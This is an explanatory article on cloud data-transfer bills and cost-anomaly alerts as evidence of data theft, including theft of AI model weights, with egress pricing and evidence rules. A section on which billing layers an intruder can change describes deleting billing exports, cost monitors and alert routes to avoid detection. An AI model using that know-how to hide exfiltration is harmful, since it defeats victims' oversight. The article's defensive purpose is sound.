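# Cloud data-transfer bills and cost alerts as evidence of data theft

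## What a cloud bill records about data leaving

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers, storage and networks, and charge by measured use. One thing they measure is egress, which is data leaving the provider's network or one of its regions (geographic groups of data centres). Used alone, the word means data sent to the internet.

Providers charge for much of this traffic, so a customer's bill records how much data left and roughly when. That record could be evidence of exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's control. A thief who copies a large database out of a company's cloud storage may add a transfer charge to the company's bill. The same could happen with the theft of an AI developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored as very large files. The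 record is interesting because the provider measures the traffic and keeps the ledger on its own systems, which an intruder who has taken over the customer's account does not control.

### From byte to invoice

Suppose a company keeps a 500-gigabyte archive in Amazon S3, the AWS storage service, in a bucket (a container for files) in the Ohio region. Someone with stolen credentials downloads the archive to a computer outside AWS. AWS counts the bytes as they leave and creates a usage record that lists the number of gigabytes, the type of usage, the account, and the period.

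Microsoft describes how its own platform then turns usage into a bill, and other providers' bills have the same basic ingredients. Each service measures usage in as much detail as it can and sends the measurements to a shared billing pipeline, some services more often than others. A rating system then uses the customer's price sheet to add a price to each record. The priced records feed the cost console and the exports, and Microsoft issues the invoice after the month closes. Microsoft's cost data shows quantities in the unit of measurement, while its invoices use the pricing unit, which may be a block of many smaller units. An investigator who wants to know how much data left should therefore start with the cost data before turning to the invoice.

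The customer gets three views of the same usage. The cost console shows charts and tables on the provider's website. The billing export is a detailed file that the provider delivers to storage the customer controls. On AWS, this file is the Cost and Usage Report, and AWS's *Creating reports* now recommends version 2.0 of it. The invoice is the monthly request for payment.

AWS can bill for more data than the thief received. If someone stops a download from S3 partway, some data is already in transit, and AWS bills it as data transferred out.

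### One line item, field by field

A row of the bill is a line item. AWS has published a worked example in which a customer traces an unexpected transfer charge to its cause, and the largest row in it looks like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resource ID | i-1234567890abcdef0 | The virtual server that sent the data |
| Usage type | APS1-DataTransfer-Out-Bytes | Data sent to the internet from the Singapore region |
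| Usage amount | 6,240.00 | Gigabytes |
| Unblended cost | 580.15 | US dollars: the amount multiplied by the account's rate |
| Resource tags | Name: web-server-prod | A label the customer attached to the server |

The identifiers are placeholders, but a customer's own export has the same columns, plus several that the example leaves out. AWS's *Line item details* lists the account that incurred the usage, the product, the operation, the rate, and the start and end of the period in universal time. In a large organisation, where one payer account receives the bill for all the others, the account field shows which account incurred the usage. The example gives no dates, but AWS follows up this row by searching a whole month of network records, which suggests that the 6,240 gigabytes are a monthly total.

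The worked example has a server's ID on a data-transfer row, although AWS says the resource ID column is optional and is blank for usage "such as data transfers and API requests". A separate S3 usage report, which AWS lets customers download by hour, day or month, also lists the bucket for each quantity. AWS's general statement therefore seems too broad. Defenders would do well to check which transfer rows in last month's export have an ID before they need them for an investigation.

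AWS produces a line item for each unique combination of product, usage type and operation, summed over the hour, day or month that the customer chose. A stolen archive and legitimate downloads from the same period can therefore be counted in one total. The line item does not identify the file, the address that received it or the person who made the request. Detecting the theft from that total requires a baseline, meaning its normal level and variation.

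The rest has to come from logs. In the worked example, AWS first checks a flow log, which records network connections with their addresses, times and byte counts, and finds three large connections from the server to outside addresses. It then uses the log of domain-name lookups to match those addresses to Amazon's shopping, video and storage services, and concludes that the traffic was legitimate.

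The method is sound, but the published figures don't support the conclusion. The three connections add up to about 8.4 gigabytes, and the line item is for 6,240, so well over 99 per cent of the traffic is unexplained. Presumably AWS printed only a few sample rows, and a real investigation would add up every outbound connection in the period. Even without its prices, the bill is useful because it gives investigators a total to check the logs against. If a month of flow logs accounts for only a small fraction of the billed bytes, either the logs are incomplete or the investigator is looking at the wrong machine.

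### The codes for where data went

The closest thing to a destination on an AWS bill is the usage type, the code for what AWS metered. AWS's *Understanding data transfer charges* sets out the main patterns. Here they are with Ohio (USE2) as the source and Mumbai (APS3) as the other region:

| Movement | Usage type | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| To the internet | USE2-DataTransfer-Out-Bytes | The sending account |
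| To another region | USE2-APS3-AWS-Out-Bytes, paired with APS3-USE2-AWS-In-Bytes | The sending side; the incoming row has no charge |
| Between availability zones in one region | USE2-DataTransfer-Regional-Bytes | Both directions, so two rows for each metered resource |

An availability zone is a separate group of data centres within a region. Traffic between zones is routine for any service that keeps spare copies of itself, so a large figure for it is usually weak evidence of theft. Traffic to a region the company has never used is more suspicious.

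Some irregularities in the codes can cause errors in a hurried search. Codes for Northern Virginia have no region prefix, so DataTransfer-Out-Bytes on its own means egress from that region, not from all regions. CloudFront, the AWS network that serves copies of files from locations near their readers, uses nearly the same code for its own traffic, and AWS tells customers to separate the two by product code. A search for the exact internet code also misses transfers over S3's accelerated route, whose codes end in "ABytes", and transfers over Direct Connect, a private line between a customer's site and AWS, whose codes contain "DataXfer-Out".

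A query written to help lower a bill can also miss some transfers. The one in AWS's worked example keeps only rows with a cost above zero, but AWS meters some transfers that it doesn't charge for. For example, the S3 codes AWS publishes include separate ones for data sent to a virtual server in the same region and for data sent to CloudFront. A security search should leave out the cost filter and sort by quantity.

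Azure has no compact code of this kind. Its line items give a meter category, a meter name and the number of units consumed on a given day. The service to look for is "Bandwidth", which Microsoft uses to cover data moving into, out of and between Azure data centres. Microsoft's *Retail Pricing API for bandwidth costs* lists the cross-zone meter as "Standard Inter-Availability Zone Data Transfer Out". Individual services can also have their own meters, such as "Inter Region Data Transfer Out" for the database service Cosmos DB.

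On Google Cloud the equivalent is the SKU description, a plain-language name for the item sold. Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* lists it with the project, location, quantity and hour of use. The detailed version of the export also identifies individual resources for many services, including Cloud Storage. The standard version does not, so whether an investigator can trace a charge to a specific resource depends on which version the customer chose, probably because of cost.

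### Why investigators turn to the bill

A bill is a poor substitute for an object-level log, which records each read or write of a stored file and is the log an investigator would most like to have. AWS calls these records CloudTrail data events. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* lists their contents: the user or role, whether that user had passed a second authentication check, the operation, the bucket and file, and the address the request came from. The records typically arrive within five minutes. With a single such record for the stolen archive, an investigator might be able to settle most of the case.

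The customer has to switch these logs on and pay for them. AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events, with no free allowance, so logging a bucket with a billion reads a month costs $1,000 a month. That is cheap for a company's most valuable files but hard to justify for a bucket of website images, so many organisations log selectively or not at all. S3 also offers server access logs, which describe each request to a bucket, but AWS's *How do I identify data transfer costs in Amazon S3?* warns that they begin only when the customer turns them on. Flow logs also need setting up in advance, so a company that had no logging in May cannot create the logs for that month after learning of a theft in June.

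Even a company that set up logging properly may have no logs of a theft, because an intruder with administrator rights can turn logging off before copying anything or delete the log files afterwards. The provider still measures the data transferred, because it uses that measurement to bill the customer.

Object-level logs are better at identifying who accessed data than at measuring how much was transferred. AWS notes that byte counts "might be available" for some operations, such as downloads. The bill measures volume well but identifies nothing more specific than the account, so each record fills a gap in the other when both survive. If only the bill survives, an investigator can say that an account in Ohio sent roughly 500 gigabytes more than usual to the internet on a certain day, but has to look elsewhere to find out who received it.

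### How finely each view divides time, and how long it lasts

The theft stands out more when each row covers a shorter period. Say the company's bucket normally sends 5 gigabytes an hour, and the thief takes the 500-gigabyte archive in two hours. An hourly record shows two hours at about fifty times the usual level. In a daily record, the total rises from 120 gigabytes to 620, still an obvious jump. Over a 30-day month, it rises from 3,600 gigabytes to 4,100, a 14 per cent increase that a busy finance team could easily attribute to growth.

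The fine detail is also the first to go. The table gives the limits for each provider's main views.

| View | Finest time step | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| AWS cost console | Hourly, if the customer opts in | 14 days of hourly data; 14 months of daily and monthly data; 38 months of monthly data if the customer opts in |
| AWS billing export | Hourly, if the customer chooses it | As long as the customer keeps the files |
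| Azure cost data | Daily | 13 months in the portal; at least seven years through Microsoft's export interface |
| Google Cloud billing export | Hourly | As long as the customer keeps the table |

AWS's *Configuring multi-year and granular data* gives the 14-day limit, which also applies to daily figures for individual resources. This edition covers the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and AWS cautions that features may differ by region. If someone discovers the theft three weeks later, the AWS console will still show daily totals, but only an export that was already running would have preserved the hour and the machine. The invoice shows only monthly totals.

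Azure keeps cost data for longer. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* states that the data is kept for at least seven years and includes resources the customer has since deleted. If an intruder created a server for the theft and then destroyed it, its usage would still appear in the cost data, but only as daily quantities.

Google Cloud customers who never set up a billing export can still get some earlier data by enabling one. If they store their first export in a multi-region location (the EU or the US), Google Cloud fills in the data from the start of the previous month, according to its *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery*. A single-region export contains nothing from before the day it was enabled. Google Cloud is also previewing a table that it holds itself. Customers cannot edit this table, and Google Cloud deletes its data after two years.

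All of these records appear after a delay. AWS refreshes its export at least once a day and treats the figures as estimates until it issues the invoice. Microsoft typically shows usage within 8 to 24 hours and closes a billing period up to 72 hours after it ends. Google Cloud does not guarantee the timing of its export. A two-hour theft will normally be over before its first row appears, so the bill can help reveal a theft afterwards but seldom helps stop one.

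Learning of a theft afterwards can still be very useful, but the format of a bill does not determine whether the company with the stolen archive will learn of it. That depends on whether the intruder could have altered the record or the company's copy of it, whether 500 gigabytes or several terabytes is enough to notice among the other charges, whether the provider charges for the route the data took, and whether anyone looks before the detailed rows expire.

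## Which parts of the billing record an intruder can change

A usage record passes through several stages between the provider's network and a person's inbox, and an intruder has more control over the later stages. Someone with administrator rights in the company's AWS account who steals the 500-gigabyte archive cannot lower AWS's count of the bytes that left, but may well be able to delete the company's copy of that count and turn off the alert that would have drawn attention to the transfer.

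How much the intruder can do also depends on which account they control. An organisation with several accounts has one payer account, and the rest are member accounts. The table compares an intruder who controls only the member account that held the archive with one who controls the payer account.

| Layer | Who can write to it | Intruder in the member account | Intruder in the payer account | What restores the truth |
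|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | The provider | Cannot change it | Cannot change it | Flow logs give a rough check |
| Provider's ledger | The provider | Can add usage, not remove it | Can add usage, not remove it | A request to the provider, or an older export |
| Issued invoice | The provider | Cannot change it | Cannot change it | A fresh download |
| Cost console | The provider, though the payer account can set some displayed prices | Cannot change the figures | Can change the prices members see | The quantities in gigabytes |
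| Billing export | Whoever controls the storage | Can damage that account's own copy | Can damage the whole organisation's copy | A new delivery from the provider |
| Alert settings | Whoever manages alerts in that account | Can delete that account's alerts | Can delete the organisation's alerts | A search of the cost data |
| Alert messages | Whoever controls the inbox or channel | Can block messages that pass through that account | Can block messages that pass through that account | A search of the cost data |

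### The meter and the ledger

In *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, Jellinek, Zhai and colleagues (2014) tested the billing systems of Amazon, Google and Rackspace. They were concerned for customers who want to check a bill, and complained that most billing events happen inside the provider's infrastructure, where customers cannot observe them. The same arrangement helps a company worried about theft, because an intruder who has taken over the company's servers cannot reach the provider's metering system.

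The provider can change its own billing records, though, and in 2026 AWS removed part of what its customers could see. After drone strikes destroyed two availability zones in its United Arab Emirates region, AWS waived the region's charges for March. In an email reproduced by longform.social, AWS also told customers that they would see no March usage for the region in the Cost and Usage Report or in Cost Explorer, the AWS cost console. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, thought the waiver was reasonable but objected to removing the usage records.

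AWS may have kept the underlying measurements, but a company that had data stolen from that region in March would find no sign of the transfer in the two places it would normally look. It would need flow logs or a copy of the export saved before the removal. The customer's intruder can't change AWS's billing record, but the customer should still have its own copy in case data is removed from the record again.

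### Corrections, credits and faults

Most changes to a bill are smaller and legitimate. AWS leaves the invoice ID column of each line item blank until the month's estimates become final, then fills it in. Refunds, credits and fees for AWS's support plans can still change the report after that. The support fees depend on the month's final charges and appear on the sixth or seventh of the next month.

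Two copies of the same month's billing record can differ even if nobody has tampered with them. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting Cost and Usage Reports*, billing views round costs differently, and customers can choose whether their export includes changes to a closed bill, while Cost Explorer always includes them. An investigator who finds a mismatch should compare the gigabytes before the dollars, because a credit lowers the cost of a transfer but should not change the quantity. If the costs differ, the investigator should rely on the invoice, which states the amount the customer owes, as AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* explains.

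Faults at the provider are harder to tell from a real event. On 16 July 2026, a configuration change in AWS's billing system broke the unit conversions used to calculate charges. Some customers saw estimates above a quadrillion dollars, while others saw sharp rises that looked believable, according to The Stack (2026). The inflated figures set off false budget and anomaly alerts. AWS's alarms detected the problem within eight minutes but did not stop the calculation or alert engineers, who learned of it from customers more than four hours later. The false figures kept appearing for about a day and a half. AWS said the fault affected estimates, not bills.

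The evidence left after the repair depended on how each company stored its billing exports. In status messages reproduced in IsDown's *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026), AWS said that customers who let each new export overwrite the last would get corrected data automatically. Customers who keep every version would have both the false file and the corrected one, and AWS told them they could delete or archive the false one. A company with an open investigation should archive it, because someone may later need to explain why an alert went off that day.

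DoiT's *Inaccurate AWS Cost Data* (2026) records another such fault besides the one in July. It began on 13 February and affected the console, Cost Explorer and the exports. DoiT, whose own cost tool relies on those feeds, did not close its incident report until 28 February. Before treating a strange figure as theft or tampering, an investigator should check whether the provider announced a fault for those dates.

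### The prices in the console

Customers cannot edit the usage figures in the cost console, but a payer account can affect the prices beside them. AWS lets the payer sort accounts into billing groups and set "pro forma" rates for each group, which are display rates that can differ from what AWS charges. Resellers and large companies have ordinary reasons to do this, but whoever controls the payer account can also influence how expensive a member account's data transfer looks.

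Billing groups also used to restrict members' access to their past costs at the original rates. Since June 2026, accounts in billing groups have kept that history in Cost Explorer (AWS, 2026). It is safer for a security check to ignore price and track gigabytes, because the transfer of the 500-gigabyte archive will then be visible whatever rate the payer has set.

### The customer's own copy

The billing export holds the most useful detail for an investigator, but it is also the copy an intruder can most easily damage. A bucket policy sets who may do what with the contents of the bucket where the export is stored, and the customer can edit that policy, according to AWS's *Setting up an Amazon S3 bucket for Cost and Usage Reports*. An intruder with administrator rights in the account that owns the bucket can delete or replace old reports, or withdraw the permission AWS needs to deliver new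 ones.

AWS is unlikely to notice if an intruder deletes or alters a billing report in the bucket. Its default policy lets it write reports there but not read or delete existing ones, according to AWS's *Setting up an Amazon S3 bucket for data exports*. A finance team that loads the files every day might notice a missing one, but an altered file could go unnoticed until someone compared it with the console.

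AWS's *Understanding your report versions* describes a setting that determines whether each new report overwrites the previous one or is saved alongside it. Overwriting gives a little protection, because the next refresh of an open month should replace a file that an intruder has altered. Keeping every version is better for an investigation, because the company can compare them. If Tuesday's file shows 620 gigabytes leaving on Monday and Friday's file shows 120 for that Monday, either AWS corrected its figures or someone changed a file, and the company can ask AWS which. With overwriting, the company would have only Friday's file.

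A company that has lost its billing files can open a support case and ask AWS to deliver the data again. While it waits, it can still read the daily totals in the console. But AWS will not backfill data under a previous organisation structure, or from before the account joined its current organisation, so a company that has recently merged or rearranged its accounts has more need of a safe copy.

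A better protection is to keep the export where the intruder can't reach it. FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026* (2026) reports that since April 2026 AWS has let companies deliver cost reports directly to a bucket in a different account. A company can use an account that runs nothing else and that only a few people can access. S3 can also lock stored files against deletion for a fixed period. An intruder who controls the production account, or even the payer account, would then have to break into another account to tamper with the reports already delivered.

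### The warning

A cost-anomaly alert is an automatic warning that spending has departed from its expected level. AWS computes it from its own cost data, which an intruder cannot edit, but the customer controls whether anyone receives it. According to AWS's *Opting out of Cost Anomaly Detection*, customers opt out by deleting all their cost monitors and alert subscriptions, after which AWS stops looking for anomalies and sending notifications. An intruder with the same permissions could also delete them.

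AWS warns that a new monitor can take 24 hours to begin detecting new anomalies, so a jump that happened while there was no monitor may never produce an alert, even after the company recreates the monitor. The company has to search the cost data for that period itself. It can also look for the monitor's deletion in AWS's CloudTrail service, which keeps a 90-day history of administrative actions. Customers cannot edit this history, and the deletion should appear in it. For a small team, a scheduled check from a separate account that the monitors still exist would probably be more useful than a more sophisticated monitor.

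The alert can also fail to arrive. AWS sends anomaly alerts by email or through its notification service, which customers can connect to a Slack or Chime channel. Each step in the delivery has its own owner and permissions. If the company's alerts go to a chat channel through the account that the intruder controls, the monitor may detect an anomaly without the alert reaching anyone. A second subscription that sends alerts to a mailbox outside that account covers this gap, provided someone reads the mailbox. The false alerts of July 2026 probably made that less likely.

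Some accounts have no such warning for an intruder to remove. AWS's billing transfer feature lets one organisation receive and manage another's bill, but AWS does not offer anomaly detection to the accounts whose bills are transferred. Outside tools may not fill the gap. Broadcom's *AWS* (2026) states that its cost tool CloudHealth did not support billing transfer as of 23 March 2026, and Broadcom asks customers not to move to billing transfer yet. Companies that have already moved can still view their usage at pro forma rates, so they can regularly check how many gigabytes are leaving.

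### Why the payer account needs its own protection

Suppose the company keeps its archive in a production account and uses a separate payer account that stores no files and runs no servers. A thief with full control of production can delete that account's logs, billing export and cost monitors. The payer's export still contains a line item for the transfer with production's account number, and the payer's monitors are still running. AWS offers managed monitors that track costs across all of an organisation's accounts and include new ones automatically.

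If a company runs everything in a single AWS account, that account is also the payer, so a thief with one set of stolen administrator credentials can change everything that a customer can change. AWS's ledger would still be available, but the company would have no reason to check it unless it already suspected a theft, and the thief could have deleted the cost alerts most likely to raise that suspicion.

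Separation shifts the risk to the payer account, where an intruder could remove the alerts for the whole organisation and damage every export stored there. It is still worthwhile because few people need daily access to a payer account, so a company can restrict it far more tightly than a production account that engineers and automated systems use constantly. If an intruder does get in, the company can recover the account, download the invoices again and ask AWS for a new copy of the report.

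### Whether to trust the meter

All of this assumes that the provider counts usage honestly and that nobody has broken into the provider's own systems. Outsiders can only partly check these assumptions. *The Nubo Virtual Services Marketplace* (2019) notes that most public cloud providers do not publish the technical details of their billing and usage-tracking systems.

Jellinek and colleagues tested AWS's metering by sending traffic along six kinds of route, three times each, and comparing the bill with the count made by the server's own operating system. For traffic to the internet, AWS billed 94.4 per cent of the measured volume on average. At that rate, the bill for the 500-gigabyte stolen archive would show about 472 gigabytes. Rackspace underbilled one-gigabyte transfers from two of 11 test servers, by 35 and 125 megabytes. Two short-lived AWS servers were also missing from one billing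 report, although every other view showed charges for them.

These tests were small and are now twelve years old, so the percentages may no longer hold. Errors this large would make it hard to tell from the bill exactly how much a thief took, but they would not hide the theft of a large archive. A company can learn how large a gap to expect by comparing its flow logs with the billed bytes in a normal month.

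Tople, Park and colleagues (2019) point out in *VERICOUNT* that provider and customer both have an incentive to misstate usage, since the provider wants a larger bill and the customer a smaller one. The provider's incentive is fairly reassuring for evidence of theft. Inflated figures might cause a false alarm, but a provider that left out egress would lose revenue. However, a thief inside the provider, either an employee or an intruder with access to its billing systems, would have a motive to remove the record and might be able to do so.

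Several research designs would reduce the need to trust the provider by taking the measurement out of its sole control. In *S-FaaS* (2018), the customer's program runs inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The enclave measures the program's resource use and signs the result. The program also adds its own tag to each measurement, so the provider cannot increase the bill by running the program needlessly. *VERICOUNT* combines hardware and software isolation in a similar way for applications in Linux containers, self-contained packages of software.

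Other designs instead share the billing ledger among several parties. *BitBill* (Chen and Chen, 2014) uses a Bitcoin-like mechanism that lets participants verify billable events themselves. The Nubo prototype records billing transactions on a private blockchain, though *The Nubo Virtual Services Marketplace* acknowledges that its billing system would need more work before real use.

A signature shows that nobody has altered a record since it was signed, but not that the set of records is complete. For theft, a missing record is a more serious danger than an altered one. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for language models, which providers bill by the token, a short piece of text. In one example, a bill includes one genuine receipt twice and leaves out another. A checker that examines each receipt separately and then adds up the total could accept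 that bill.

The TokenProv system requires exactly one receipt for every call where there is evidence that a provider accepted it. Anyone who kept a signed record of a call can also send it directly to the auditor, which can then detect a receipt missing from the bill. The guarantee covers only calls for which someone kept evidence. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to cheat, and the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request.

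That study did not cover data transfer, but the same reasoning applies. A company that doubts its provider's count needs a transfer record that the provider did not produce. For most customers, the closest substitute is a flow log stored outside the affected account, which is only partly independent because the provider's systems also generate it. Records from the company's own network equipment would be better where they exist, though they will not show a download that went directly from the cloud to a thief's computer.

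### Using the record in court

In US federal courts, a party that offers a bill as evidence must show that it is authentic and address the hearsay rule, which excludes most out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. Courts usually admit bills under the business records exception, Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The business must have made the record at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge, and must make and keep such records as a regular practice. A records custodian or another qualified witness can testify to this or sign a certification under Rule 902(11) instead of appearing in court. The other side may still argue that the source of the information or the method of preparing the record was untrustworthy.

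Two further rules, in force since December 2017, suit cloud records well. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify that an electronic process produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certification for copied data, usually using a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. A hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed. If the company takes its export from a bucket that the thief controlled for a week, the hash cannot show whether the file was altered during that week, and a defence lawyer could reasonably object. A fresh copy from AWS, with AWS's certification and the invoice IDs filled in, avoids most of that objection.

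## What a multi-terabyte transfer costs

A company is unlikely to use its cloud bill as evidence in court unless something on the bill first looks wrong. Whether a theft makes the bill look wrong depends on what the provider charges for the transfer and how much the company spends on everything else. The stolen 500-gigabyte archive would add about $45 to the company's AWS bill, and a theft ten times that size would add about $450. A small business might well notice these charges, but a large AI developer could easily miss them.

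### How providers price a gigabyte

Providers charge for egress in tiers, much as many countries tax income in bands, except that the rate usually falls as the volume rises. A free monthly allowance works as a first tier with a price of zero. The charge for sending V gigabytes in a month is the sum over all the tiers:

C(V) = Σᵢ pᵢ × max(0, min(V, uᵢ) − uᵢ₋₁)

Here pᵢ is the price per gigabyte in tier i, which runs from uᵢ₋₁ to uᵢ gigabytes. The factor after pᵢ is the number of gigabytes that fall in that tier, and it is zero if the month's total doesn't reach the tier.

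Didier quotes an AWS example in *calculating data transfer costs for downloading files from an s3 bucket*, an answer on AWS's question forum. A customer in Northern Virginia sends 2 terabytes a day to the internet for 31 days, half from S3 and half from its servers. AWS adds the two together and counts 1,024 gigabytes to the terabyte, which makes 63,488 gigabytes. The first 10 terabytes cost $0.09 a gigabyte, the next 40 cost $0.085 and the remaining 12 cost $0.07. The total is $5,263.27 with the one free gigabyte in the example, and would be $5,254.36 with the current allowance of 100.

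These are the list prices in the second half of 2026 for data sent to the internet. Google Cloud bills by the gibibyte (GiB), which is about 7 per cent larger than a gigabyte of one billion bytes.

| Provider and route | Free each month | Price per GB (Google Cloud: per GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, from Northern Virginia | 100 GB | $0.09 up to 10 TB, $0.085 up to 50 TB, $0.07 up to 150 TB |
| Azure, from North America or Europe, over Microsoft's network | 100 GB | $0.087 for the next 10 TB, $0.083 for 40 TB, $0.07 for 100 TB, $0.05 for 350 TB |
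| Azure, from the same regions, over public internet carriers | 100 GB | $0.08 for the next 10 TB, $0.065 for 40 TB, $0.06 for 100 TB, $0.04 for 350 TB |
| Google Cloud Premium Tier, to North America | 1 GiB | $0.12 up to 1,024 GiB, $0.11 up to 10,240 GiB, $0.08 above |
| Google Cloud Premium Tier, to mainland China | None | $0.23 up to 1,024 GiB, $0.22 up to 10,240 GiB, $0.20 above |
| Google Cloud Standard Tier | 200 GiB | $0.085 up to 10,240 GiB, $0.065 up to 153,600 GiB, $0.045 above |

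The Azure rows come from Microsoft's *Bandwidth pricing* and the Google Cloud rows from Google Cloud's *All networking pricing*, both as of 25 August 2026. The $0.09 AWS rate is well supported. AWS's *Amazon S3* still used it for Ireland on 7 October 2026, and its *Amazon VPC* uses it for Ohio. The two lower AWS rates come from the example Didier quotes, which dates from April 2024 or earlier, so they are worth checking before pricing more than 10 terabytes.

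The sending region can affect the price more than the choice of provider. Azure's first paid tier costs $0.12 a gigabyte from Asia and $0.181 from South America, the latter about twice the North American rate. AWS also sets its price by the region the data leaves, regardless of destination.

Google Cloud's default Premium Tier also sets the price by destination. It lists separate items for data sent to North America, Europe, mainland China and several other groups of countries, and counts usage for each separately. The bill may therefore show an investigator which part of the world received the data, which AWS's code for internet traffic does not. The destination is only a lead, because the thief could have rented or broken into the receiving computer.

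### How large a stolen model would be

The size of a file of model weights is easy to estimate:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the learned numbers in the model. Developers commonly store each one in two bytes, or in one byte for a smaller copy that is cheaper to run. Mistral Large 4 has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters, so it takes up about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.05 terabytes at one. At half a byte, which some compact versions use, it would be about 0.53 terabytes, close to the size of the stolen archive.

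These sizes cover only the finished weights. During training, developers also save checkpoints so they can resume after a failure. A full checkpoint includes extra numbers that the training program needs and can be several times the size of the weights. Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need those numbers, so the size of the weights is a better estimate of the minimum a thief would have to take.

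A file's size may not match the figure on a bill because the two can use different units. A file of 1.05 trillion bytes is 1,050 gigabytes in decimal units but only about 978 gibibytes, and Google Cloud would bill the smaller number. AWS's figure is probably similar, because its pricing examples count 1,024 megabytes to the gigabyte. An investigator looking for a 1,050-gigabyte file should therefore consider that a jump of 978 on the bill may account for all of it.

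### The charge for 1, 5 and 20 terabytes

One terabyte holds roughly one copy of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Five terabytes holds a little over two copies at two bytes per parameter, and 20 terabytes could hold several versions or a large training checkpoint. The table uses the formula to price each size, assuming that nothing else left the account that month and counting each terabyte as 1,000 of the provider's billing units.

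| Provider and route | 1 TB | 5 TB | 20 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $81 | $441 | $1,742 |
| Azure, Microsoft's network | $78 | $426 | $1,692 |
| Azure, public internet carriers | $72 | $392 | $1,444 |
| Google Cloud Premium Tier, to North America | $120 | $560 | $1,917 |
| Google Cloud Premium Tier, to mainland China | $230 | $1,110 | $4,215 |
| Google Cloud Standard Tier | $68 | $408 | $1,488 |

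At $0.09 a gigabyte, transferring 5 terabytes costs about $450. The exact AWS charge is $441 because of the free allowance. Even the most expensive 20-terabyte route in the table costs less than $5,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model.

Transferring one copy of the two-byte model, at 2.1 terabytes, out of AWS would cost $180. Providers set these prices to cover the cost of carrying data and perhaps to discourage customers from leaving. The data's value doesn't affect the price, so a stolen model costs as much to send as any other data of the same size.

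### Other charges from the same copy

A large transfer can also create smaller charges, each with its own row in the billing export. These rows can confirm the main transfer charge or show part of the route the data took inside the provider's network. The table uses AWS's prices for 5,000 gigabytes.

| Step | Price | Cost for 5,000 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download requests to storage, at 8 MB a request | $0.0004 per 1,000 requests | $0.25 |
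| Move from Northern Virginia to Ohio | $0.01 per GB | $50 |
| Move from Oregon to Northern Virginia | $0.02 per GB | $100 |
| Passage through an address-translation gateway | $0.045 per GB, plus $0.045 an hour | $225, plus the hours |
| S3's accelerated route to the internet | $0.04 per GB | $200 |

Download programs usually split large files into pieces, and at 8 megabytes a piece, a 5-terabyte copy takes 625,000 requests. The charge for these requests is trivial. The $0.0004 price comes from an AWS example for S3 Tables, a version of S3 for structured data, but even at Didier's price of $0.01 per 1,000 requests, the total would be only $6.25. For a bucket that normally receives a few thousand requests a day, the number of requests could be as strong a sign of theft as the gigabytes transferred. It would mean little for a bucket that serves a busy website.

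A network address translation (NAT) gateway lets servers without a public address reach the internet. AWS charges for every gigabyte that passes through it, whatever the source or destination, and adds the normal egress charge for data sent on to the internet. If a thief copied 5 terabytes from such a server, the gateway and egress rows of the bill would each rise by about 5,000 gigabytes, and the two charges would total about $666. The gateway row would rise even if the data went to a destination that AWS doesn't charge for. However, a thief who downloads directly from S3 to an outside computer doesn't use the gateway, so an unchanged gateway row doesn't show that no data left.

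Moving data between regions costs less than sending it to the internet. Azure charges $0.02 a gigabyte within North America or within Europe, and $0.05 from either to another continent. Google Cloud's rates match Azure's within North America and between North America and Europe, but it charges $0.14 for traffic to or from South America. If a thief copied data from Oregon to Northern Virginia and then out of AWS, the bill would contain two charges, often hours apart. The first might be more useful because it shows which region the data came from.

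Copying old archives can also add retrieval charges to the bill. AWS charges for retrieving data from several of its cheaper storage classes, which customers use for files they rarely read. Anyone who wants to read a file in the coldest classes must first ask AWS to restore it, and the customer also pays to store the restored copy for as long as that person chose to keep it. A company that keeps a 5-terabyte archive in cold storage and hasn't opened it for a year should normally see no retrieval charges. A sudden charge for thousands of gigabytes would be worth asking about, even if it were smaller than the egress charge.

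### The same charge on a small bill and a large one

Intercept's *Azure Cloud Costs* prices a small business system at $100.88 a month. The system has five virtual servers, 400 gigabytes of storage and a small program that runs 4 million times a day. Adding $426 for a 5-terabyte transfer would raise the monthly bill to about $527, more than five times its usual size, and anyone who looked at the bill would notice the increase.

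However, this comparison makes the bill look like a better warning than it is, because a business that stores 400 gigabytes doesn't have 5 terabytes to steal. Copying out all 400 gigabytes once would cost about $26 if the business transferred no other data out that month, or about $35 if it had already used its free allowance. That would raise its usual bill of about $100 by roughly a quarter to a third. An owner who knows the usual amount would probably ask why, but a bookkeeper who handles dozens of suppliers might not.

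If a large AI developer spends $10 million a day on cloud services, a figure assumed here for scale, a 5-terabyte theft at $450 would add 0.0045 per cent to one day's bill. The developer spends that much about every four seconds. The 20-terabyte transfer, at $1,742 on AWS, would add about 0.017 per cent. Adding 1 per cent would take $100,000 in egress charges. At Azure's lowest listed rate on its own network, $0.05 a gigabyte, that is 2 million gigabytes, or about 950 copies of the 2.1-terabyte model. In practice, the developer's prices would probably not be public, since AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud all ask customers who send more than about 500 terabytes a month to contact them.

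A theft is easier to spot when transfer charges are looked at alone. CloudBolt's *aws data transfer pricing* cites a 2019 article that put Apple's 2017 spending on AWS data transfer at close to $50 million, or about $137,000 a day. A theft that added $450 in transfer charges would equal about a third of 1 per cent of that daily figure, which is much more than 0.0045 per cent but would still be hard to see.

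The same article found that transfer costs rose by 50 per cent in 2018 for seven of the ten biggest spenders. A customer that spends $137,000 a day and grows at that rate adds roughly $150 to its daily transfer cost every day. The theft would look like three days of ordinary growth. These figures are old and describe different businesses, so they don't show how much data an AI developer sends. But they suggest that a few terabytes would be hard to spot in a large customer's transfer total, and that a useful check has to examine a much smaller part of the bill.

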